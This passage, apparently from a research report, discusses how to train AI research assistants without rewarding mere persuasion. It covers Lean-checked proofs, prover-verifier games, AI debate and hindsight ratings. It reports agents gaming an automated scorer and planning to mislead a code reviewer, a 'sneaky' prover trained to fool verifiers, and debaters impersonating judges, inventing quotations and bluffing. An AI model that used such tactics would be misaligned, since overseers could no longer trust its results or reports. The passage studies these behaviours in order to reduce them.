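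Even a thorough check doesn't remove persuasion that a model already has. In the earlier example of polished answers, suppose correctness earns 2 points, polish earns nothing and the pressure is 1. Correct answers rise from 60 to 92 per cent of all answers, and answers that are both wrong and polished fall from 12 to 2.5 per cent. But 30 per cent of both right and wrong answers are still polished, so the remaining mistakes are as convincing as before.

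Rewarding verified results is still useful to a developer who has already removed most of the model's persuasive skill. If only 3 per cent of answers are polished at the start, the share stays at 3 per cent under this method, whereas approval training at the same pressure would raise it to 8 per cent. Real training may not keep the share constant, since OLMo 3 became more agreeable during training on verifiable rewards.

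### Proofs that a computer can check

Verifiable rewards suit mathematics better than almost any other subject, but mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, which takes an expert to check. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, three former medallists graded its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports an earlier remark by the mathematician Terence Tao about training on such proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) likewise describes research-level proofs as hard to verify without expert review.

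Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of this work. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

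Readers had to check the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after publication because a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two dependent papers used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is most concerned about the proofs that nobody has yet verified in Lean.

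A proof checker is especially valuable when a model makes many attempts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempted proofs are right, and careful reviewers accept all of those and only 3 per cent of the wrong ones. They still accept 27 wrong proofs, 21 per cent of all they accept. Persuasive writing could raise that share considerably, but it would not make Lean accept a wrong proof.

Lean checks only the statement that someone has put into code. If that statement contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept it. A model rewarded for proving statements it formalised itself could therefore learn to write easy statements that resemble hard ones. A developer can prevent this by having a mathematician settle the formal statement before the model tries to prove it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*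 also lists assumptions and significance among what mathematicians must still judge.

A proof checker also can't establish whether a result is new. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The announcement would have been wrong even if a proof checker had passed every solution.

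People also have to decide which results matter. OpenAI chose the 722 manuscripts as significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field and considered only seven notable. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae.

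A mathematical assistant could still get most of its training reward from Lean if people supplied the problems. Raters' opinions would then influence which problems it worked on but have little effect on which proofs were rewarded. Clear writing would need separate attention, since Lean also accepts unreadable proofs. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better.

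### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

In most other fields, a check measures something related to the goal, not the goal itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and concealing uncertainty. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours.

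The score combined results from three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, an evaluation program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored 0. The program also disqualified methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

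The agents never saw the test questions and had no access to one further benchmark. On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on that benchmark. On the seven problems that 28 experienced researchers had also worked on, the agents' best methods beat the researchers' best ideas. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

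A method could score well without convincing anyone. But people had chosen the ten problems, defined the behaviour to reduce in each and decided which benchmarks to trust. Those choices affected whether the improvements were real. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, their methods did not generalise.

None of the benchmarks measured whether a person would accept the trained model's wrong answers. Fixed rules or language models graded the output, so a method could reduce sycophancy while its effect on persuasion went unmeasured. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know after removing persuasion.

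Scoring by results created its own incentives to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in ten it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

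### Research questions without a test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose questions that no benchmark could settle. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to graphics processors. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent's papers received scores of 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

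Most of the engineering could be checked by running it. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote code to reproduce their results. The reviewers objected to things that such checks would miss. David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, thought the main traits looked hand-picked and the experiments were hard to understand. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tested a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a conclusion that would not follow even if every number in the paper were right.

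Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but they hedged so heavily that Africa found it hard to tell what they had done. Their papers therefore failed to persuade readers who had spent months on the same question. A reader with less knowledge and only an hour might have accepted the negative result.

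The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways when run on one of the questions, so the result probably doesn't depend on a single model or its software.

A laboratory could use verifiable rewards to train an agent to do this kind of engineering. If it also wanted to improve the agent's judgement about what an experiment shows, it would need a way to reward good judgement, and the obvious way is to ask experts which paper they prefer.

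### Where approval returns

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a photograph shows a bus, cause no trouble because almost anyone can do them. The researchers are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

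Choosing what to measure is one such task. Researchers can't safely release a possibly dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in an artificial test. Someone has to judge how well the test predicts the model's behaviour elsewhere. If an assistant proposes the test and people choose it because the proposal is convincing, every method later optimised against that test will inherit its flaws, even if a program does all the scoring.

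A program can check each study in a body of evidence, but someone still has to judge how far the studies depend on each other. Suppose ten studies each report that a new model is safe, and each is twice as likely to report this about a safe model as about an unsafe one. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies bring the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1 per cent that the model is unsafe. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, they count as one study, and the risk is 33 per cent. A persuasive summary could easily make the studies look more independent than they are.

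Even tasks that look well defined involve smaller judgements. An agent searching for failures in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test and how to present what it finds. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to hand over more of these decisions as automation progresses, until human researchers resemble a funding body that steers the work and evaluates the results. Proposals to a funding body succeed by convincing people, so an assistant trained on which proposals won support would learn to persuade.

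Conceptual research depends on readers' judgment even more. If an assistant proposes a definition of manipulation, researchers can test it on clear examples, but they can't find out by experiment whether it classifies borderline cases correctly. They have to read the argument for the definition and decide whether they accept it.

In many fields, later experiments correct these judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research on very capable models can't rely on later correction, because a mistaken judgement may lead developers to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

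Developers can still use verified results to reward some kinds of judgement. A developer could ask an assistant to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it, then score the prediction against the outcome. An assistant that understood what made models behave well would score higher than one that only wrote well about it. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this kind of training but warn that it is no better than the experiments it uses. If an honesty test doesn't measure honesty, a model may predict the test's results perfectly and still know little about honesty.

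### AI models as judges

A developer could pass these remaining judgements to another AI model. If that judge learned from human ratings, it may have the same weaknesses as the raters. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, for example, preferred wrong answers stated directly over hedged wrong answers. A judge can also make mistakes of its own. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a small policy learned to make a larger model approve wrong arithmetic that few people would have accepted.

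Judges do better when they can inspect the work. Chen and colleagues had one AI monitor read each method's code before approving it, and another compare the code with the agent's written description. Eight of the 39 methods flagged for cheating involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. In one, the agent wanted to use training data close to a benchmark and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of these eight methods reached the top three. But the count includes only attempts that a later monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

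The experiment is encouraging about rule-breaking, which a judge can find in code, but research quality is harder to assess. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents seek reviews from a second AI agent and three outside reviewing tools. The second agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But it listed the serious criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents whose work was reviewed mostly responded by adding caveats.

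The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. A developer who used that tool's recommendations as a reward would have rewarded work that experts later rejected. The stricter reviewers look better, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To find out whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research, a developer would have to test it on good and poor papers with equally polished writing.

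A model's scepticism can be as hard to interpret as its praise. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's more striking new results, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite as a proof without a full expert audit. That may have been good judgement or a habit of distrusting surprising claims. Mathematicians can settle it by checking the proof, but many judgements about AI safety can't be checked in this way.

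AI judges are most useful when they help verify results, for example by comparing a report with the code and data behind it. When a judge has only an argument to read, training on its rewards is still training on approval.

### One model to solve and another to explain

A laboratory could also split the work between two models. It would reward the first, the solver, only for results that pass checks, and use the second, the explainer, to describe those results to people. The solver would never be rewarded for convincing anyone, and the explainer would not choose which answer to defend.

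OpenAI followed a similar sequence for ten mathematical results in August 2026, though it used one model throughout. According to the company's account, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalised each argument in Lean. Readers could rely on Lean to check the logic, so misleading prose could deceive them only about what Lean did not check, such as whether the formal statement matched the claim in the manuscript.

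The benefit of separating the solver from the explainer depends on how well the solver's answers are checked. Suppose the explainer is so persuasive that readers accept 90 per cent of its claims, whether right or wrong. If checks have reduced the solver's error rate to 5 per cent, 5 per cent of the accepted claims are wrong. If there is no good check and 40 per cent of the solver's answers are wrong, 40 per cent of the accepted claims are wrong. The explainer is fairly safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. Separating the two roles therefore helps least on open questions, which lack good checks and where the concern about approval training is strongest.

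The explainer can also mislead people about a correct result. It might describe an improvement on ten benchmarks as proof that a model is honest, or leave out the conditions under which a method failed. Training it on readers' ratings would reward it for misleading them whenever they didn't notice. Training it only to imitate human writing avoids that reward, but it can still learn to persuade from persuasive examples.

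An explainer may not know why the solver's answer is right. The reading task in the appendix by Wen and colleagues is a crude version of this arrangement, with one model as both solver and explainer. Verified rewards made more of the model's answers correct, but its arguments still came mainly from imitation, and readers were often left unsure. A scientist given a correct recommendation with a poor explanation would have similar trouble, because they couldn't check the reasoning or tell when the recommendation would stop applying.

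Chen and colleagues used a procedure that could keep the explainer closer to the evidence. Before any training run, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then locked the text so the agent could not invent a better motivation after seeing the score. A monitor rejected the paper if it differed materially from the code or omitted a detail needed to reproduce the work.

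A laboratory could extend this to results by having the solver record every run and having a program check the explainer's figures against that record. The solver could also state in advance which result would count against its hypothesis. These rules would catch missing runs and altered numbers, but the explainer could follow all of them and still write a report that is hard to understand or gives too much weight to favourable evidence. The explainer would therefore need a separate reward for helping readers judge correctly. Prover-verifier training is meant to provide one by rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check.

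## Rewarding explanations that help readers judge correctly

A developer can keep a reader in the training process without rewarding whatever pleases the reader. The reward can depend on whether a weaker model can tell right answers from wrong ones, whether an answer survives an opponent's criticism, or how the advice turned out. The developer can also keep the ordinary approval reward and subtract a penalty for flattery. These methods differ most in how much the developer must already know about the right answers.

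### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model.

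To keep solutions legible, meaning easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. They wanted completeness, which means that the prover finds correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, which means that the verifier rejects wrong solutions, even from a prover trying to fool it. These properties roughly match the two halves of the acceptance test for explanations, with a small model in place of the human reader.

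Each round of training had two phases:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones, using an equal number of each from earlier provers.
2. They trained the prover, telling it at random to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that did.

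Both the helpful and the sneaky prover received −1 for any solution that the verifier scored below the batch average. For an above-average solution, the helpful prover earned the verifier's score if the solution was correct and lost that amount if it was wrong, while the sneaky prover's rewards were the reverse. The next verifier trained on the sneaky prover's successes, so a trick that had worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

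Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, and the helpful prover solved more problems. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover was much better at mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training against a small verifier helped people judge solutions, since the reward used no human ratings.

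In a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and contractors caught fewer of them. The same caution applies to a comparison in which the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people judged the solutions no better than before. If that result holds, retraining the verifier between rounds is not enough to help people judge correctly, and the prover also needs a reward for being right.

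The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with an equal amount, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself, although they did not tune every size carefully.

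### What legibility costs

The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as the model trained purely on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They suggest that a developer might avoid it by letting one model solve the problem and training another to rewrite the solution for readers, the division between solver and explainer described earlier.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this arrangement. It keeps the solver fixed and trains a translator to turn each solution into a form a verifier can check. The solutions looked more legible, and the system lost no accuracy. But the paper leaves human studies to future work, so it has not shown that the translator helps people catch mistakes.

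Prover-verifier training is awkward for a developer who wants to remove persuasion, because it deliberately teaches a network to write convincing falsehoods. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions. An instruction to be helpful might keep the skill out of ordinary use, but anyone who changed the instruction could still use it. A developer could instead train the sneaky prover as a separate model and discard it afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers, but did not use them to train the helpful prover.

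The method also requires known answers, which are used to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to determine the prover's reward. Such answers are plentiful in school mathematics but usually unavailable for research questions. Kirchner and colleagues could only hope that legibility learned on answered questions would carry over to open ones.

Several human readers may miss the same flaw for the same reason, just as raters can share a bias. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that work on verifying model outputs outside training usually assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. The paper's mathematical model allows for mistakes and doesn't require rounds of checking to be independent.

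### Debate in front of a judge who lacks the text

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed for AI safety in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. The developer rewards each debater for winning, so training requires the judge's verdict but doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

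Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used in their study of paid evaluators. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it over three rounds, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time and the judge questions the model.

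| Condition | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers in this experiment made the debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 16 arguments and having another model pick the one most likely to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters led model judges to the right answer more often, while more persuasive consultants led them to the wrong one more often. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained models to win debates against copies of themselves. This training made model judges more accurate, but training a consultant to persuade them did not.

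These results weaken the case for removing persuasion. If two assistants argue against each other, their persuasive skill may help the reader find the truth, and removing it could make such debates less useful for oversight.

### Why an opponent changes the effect of persuasion

A simple model shows how the same skill can help in a debate and do harm without an opponent. Suppose an argument adds s + t to the log-odds of its conclusion when the conclusion is true, and s − t when it is false. Here s is persuasive skill that works equally well for truth and falsehood, and t is the advantage of having the truth on one's side. The judge starts undecided, and a lone adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. If t is 0.5, the judge's accuracy is:

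| Persuasive skill, s | One adviser | Two equally skilled opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 73% |
| 2 | 55% | 73% |
| 4 | 51% | 73% |

With one adviser, more skill (s) makes the judge accept nearly everything, so accuracy falls towards chance. With two opponents, s cancels out and the judge's log-odds of choosing the truth are 2t, so accuracy depends only on t, the advantage of arguing for the truth. If greater skill also raises t from 0.5 to 1, accuracy rises from 73 to 88 per cent.

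Khan and colleagues gave debaters two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for arguing right answers and one for arguing wrong ones. More persuasive debaters tended to have a larger advantage when arguing right answers. But the underlying language model affected persuasiveness more than the selection of arguments did, so the larger advantage may partly reflect better reading and reasoning, which a developer would keep after removing persuasion.

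Persuasion also cancels out only if the debaters are equally skilled at it. If t is 0.5 and s is higher by 1 for the debater arguing for the wrong answer, the judge can only guess, and with a larger gap the judge does worse than chance. A laboratory that removed persuasion from its critics but not from its assistant would create this problem. Removing it only from the assistant would make the assistant's mistakes easier to expose, but a much more persuasive critic could also talk the judge out of correct answers.

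### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and more direct evidence, because the researchers rewarded a model for winning debates throughout a long period of reinforcement learning. Rohin Shah, who had defended human oversight in his exchange with Garrabrant, is a co-author. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems and, under different instructions, criticised the solutions. A smaller model, kept fixed during training, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

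The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Late in training, almost every solution contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward rose, but its accuracy fell after an early peak.

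With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on verified answers. Accuracy also held up as training continued, which is more useful for research because a developer without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks or know when to stop.

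Some simpler changes backfired. The solver exploited the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions side by side, as in ordinary preference training, than when it saw one at a time. Requiring numbered steps also did worse than the baseline, perhaps because numbered steps may make an answer look easier to check without helping the judge spot errors.

The debaters' behaviour was less encouraging. The critic's standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it earned more reward by attacking them. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers imposed limits of up to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They acknowledge that the word limits also prevent the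 critic from fully explaining subtle errors.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and bluffed in capital letters. Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the judge's accuracy, but the solver also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations. Because the solver and critic shared weights, a developer who later used the model as a research assistant would need to check whether it had kept these manipulative tactics.

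Another 2026 study, led by Wells, used a similar set-up with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. The study's model had already nearly mastered the mathematics problems and the task of judging them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the researchers therefore limited how much it could reason, which may help explain why the two studies' results differed. Both studies used mathematics and AI judges, so neither shows how debate training affects people.

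### Human judges in newer debates

Two recent studies tested debate on people who already had their own beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

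Of the 92 people who read a debate, 38 (41.3 per cent) chose the right statement beforehand and 53 (57.6 per cent) did afterwards. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than guessing, since each question had two options. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

This study supports the earlier finding that an opponent helps, but its result is much weaker than the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues reported. Their judges had been trained and selected, and could rely on verified quotations from a single story that contained the answer. The participants in the newer study had only the debaters' arguments and often began with a false belief. Carro and colleagues summarise earlier work in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, unless the debaters had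 information that the judge lacked.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues counted votes that judges had cast independently after a debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, and to 65.3 per cent when they gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges. Letting people discuss their verdicts brought no clear further gain. A laboratory that used debates to rate an assistant could therefore collect scientists' verdicts before the scientists talked to one another.

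AI judges did not show the same pattern. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after a debate, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent after debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people they imitated. Developers therefore can't assume that an AI judge will respond to a debate as a human would.

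When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in groups of three, judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while judges who were alone in holding the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. In groups that mixed different models and personas, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Similar judges may therefore reinforce a mistake by agreeing with each other.

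### When removing persuasion would weaken oversight

For debate to help, a critic must be able to persuade the judge as well as know the answer. When Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a critic, it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. If a developer weakened such a critic's ability to persuade, the critic would still know the answer but couldn't convince the judge of it.

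The value of that ability depends on several conditions, the most obvious being that the assistant has an opponent. A scientist who asks an assistant for advice and gets one report is in the position of the judge in consultancy, where Khan and colleagues found that persuasion did harm. Evidence that debate works therefore gives a laboratory no reason to keep persuasion in an assistant that it uses without an opponent.

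The opponent must also know something useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined whether debate helps a weaker judge assign better reward labels than consultancy or the answer alone does. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On an open research question, both debaters may be guessing. Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot and miss the same flaw.

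The judge needs evidence that can settle the dispute, such as a genuine quotation, a log file or a calculation. Without it, a false objection may look as good as a true one. Debate theorists also worry about obfuscated arguments, which contain a mistake that even an honest debater can't locate, though the debater may know that the conclusion is wrong.

Finally, the judge must not have biases that let a debater gain more from length, confidence or invented quotations than from defending the true answer. Raters who favour assertive answers could cause the same problem in a debate as in ordinary preference training if the debater defending the wrong answer sounded surer.

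If these conditions hold, a laboratory might want to keep a persuasive critic that is separate from its assistant and used only in debates whose records others can inspect. The assistant would still need enough skill to defend a correct answer against that critic. Removing persuasion entirely would therefore have a drawback that the simplest version of the proposal ignores. But the evidence comes from tests with known answers, mostly in reading and mathematics. Kenton and colleagues consider open-ended research one of the tasks that most need methods like debate, and they leave tasks without automatic checks to future work.

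### Rating advice after its consequences

Another approach is to have people rate an answer later. In ordinary approval training, the rater has to predict how good the advice will be, and the assistant's words can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, the study of shopping assistants described earlier, Liang and colleagues showed the rater what happened after the simulated buyer acted on the advice, and only then asked for a rating.

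Waiting for real consequences can be slow or dangerous, so they also proposed simulating them. A language model acting as a world model predicts the outcome of the user's decision without seeing the conversation. The assistant can therefore influence the decision but not the predicted outcome of that decision. For example, praising a bad television might persuade someone to buy it, but wouldn't improve the predicted result of buying it.

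The researchers tested the trained assistants on 200 people, who had to buy a product that met a given requirement. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. An unsuitable purchase scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
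| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants until they learned the outcome, so a developer comparing immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that gave much better advice. This result supports hindsight feedback for real users, although language models supplied the ratings used in training and the participants read answers that the researchers had generated in advance.

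The consequences of many research decisions are harder to simulate than those of a purchase. A table of product features was enough to determine whether the buyer had chosen well. An assistant that recommends a safety method may affect several later experiments before anyone learns whether the method works. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate for such long causal chains.

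Errors in the simulation also affect what the assistant learns. Suppose advice scores 1 point if the simulator predicts that following it will succeed, and −1 if it predicts failure. If the simulator is right 80 per cent of the time for both good and bad advice, good advice averages 0.6 points and bad advice averages −0.6. If it is right only half the time, both average zero, so training doesn't favour good advice over bad. A consistent mistake is worse, because training would reward advice that agreed with it, even though the assistant could not have caused the mistake through persuasion.

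Sometimes people never see the outcome that would show whether advice was good. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything received no further information before rating the assistant again. Similarly, researchers who are advised to drop a promising experiment don't find out what it would have shown. A laboratory could measure the loss by running a random sample of the rejected experiments, at least when they are cheap and safe.

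Hindsight feedback also rewards good decisions more directly than good explanations. A scientist who chose a sound method for a bad reason might still rate the assistant highly if the method worked. The laboratory would need to ask separately whether the explanation helped the scientist recognise when the method would fail.

### The smallest penalty on agreement

A developer can also correct the reward without changing the raters or the timing. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with users' false beliefs. Training with this penalty produces the policy described earlier, which stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF without increasing that agreement.

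For each prompt in which the user is wrong, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β r) among agreeing answers and corrections, respectively. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by exp(−βλ), which exactly cancels the increase. If training would already reduce agreement, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. The penalty doesn't change the relative chances that RLHF would give any two agreeing answers, or any two corrections, so the model keeps whatever else training taught it about writing a good answer of either kind.

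The right penalty, λ, depends on the pressure. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer earned 1, while 19 in 20 corrections earned 0 and the rest earned 3. At pressure 1, λ is about 0.33. At pressure 2, λ is zero because the few corrections that earned 3 make agreement rarer even without a penalty. A penalty of 0.85, the difference in average reward, would be larger than necessary in both cases.

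Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps average sycophancy at its starting level, though sycophancy could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

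The penalty needs one label for whether an answer agrees with the user and another for whether the user is wrong. Without the second label, the developer would also punish the assistant for agreeing with users who were right. Even agreement is hard to detect, because a user may only imply a belief and an answer may support it through selective framing. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against a detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

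### Why a penalty on persuasion needs a label for manipulation

The same formula works for any behaviour a developer can label as present or absent. If the developer labelled every answer that changes readers' minds, the penalty would discourage sound explanations as well as manipulation. In the earlier example where correct answers were more often polished than wrong ones, cancelling the reward for polish would keep the share of answers that were both polished and wrong at 6 per cent instead of 11, but accuracy would also stay at 60 per cent instead of rising to 67.

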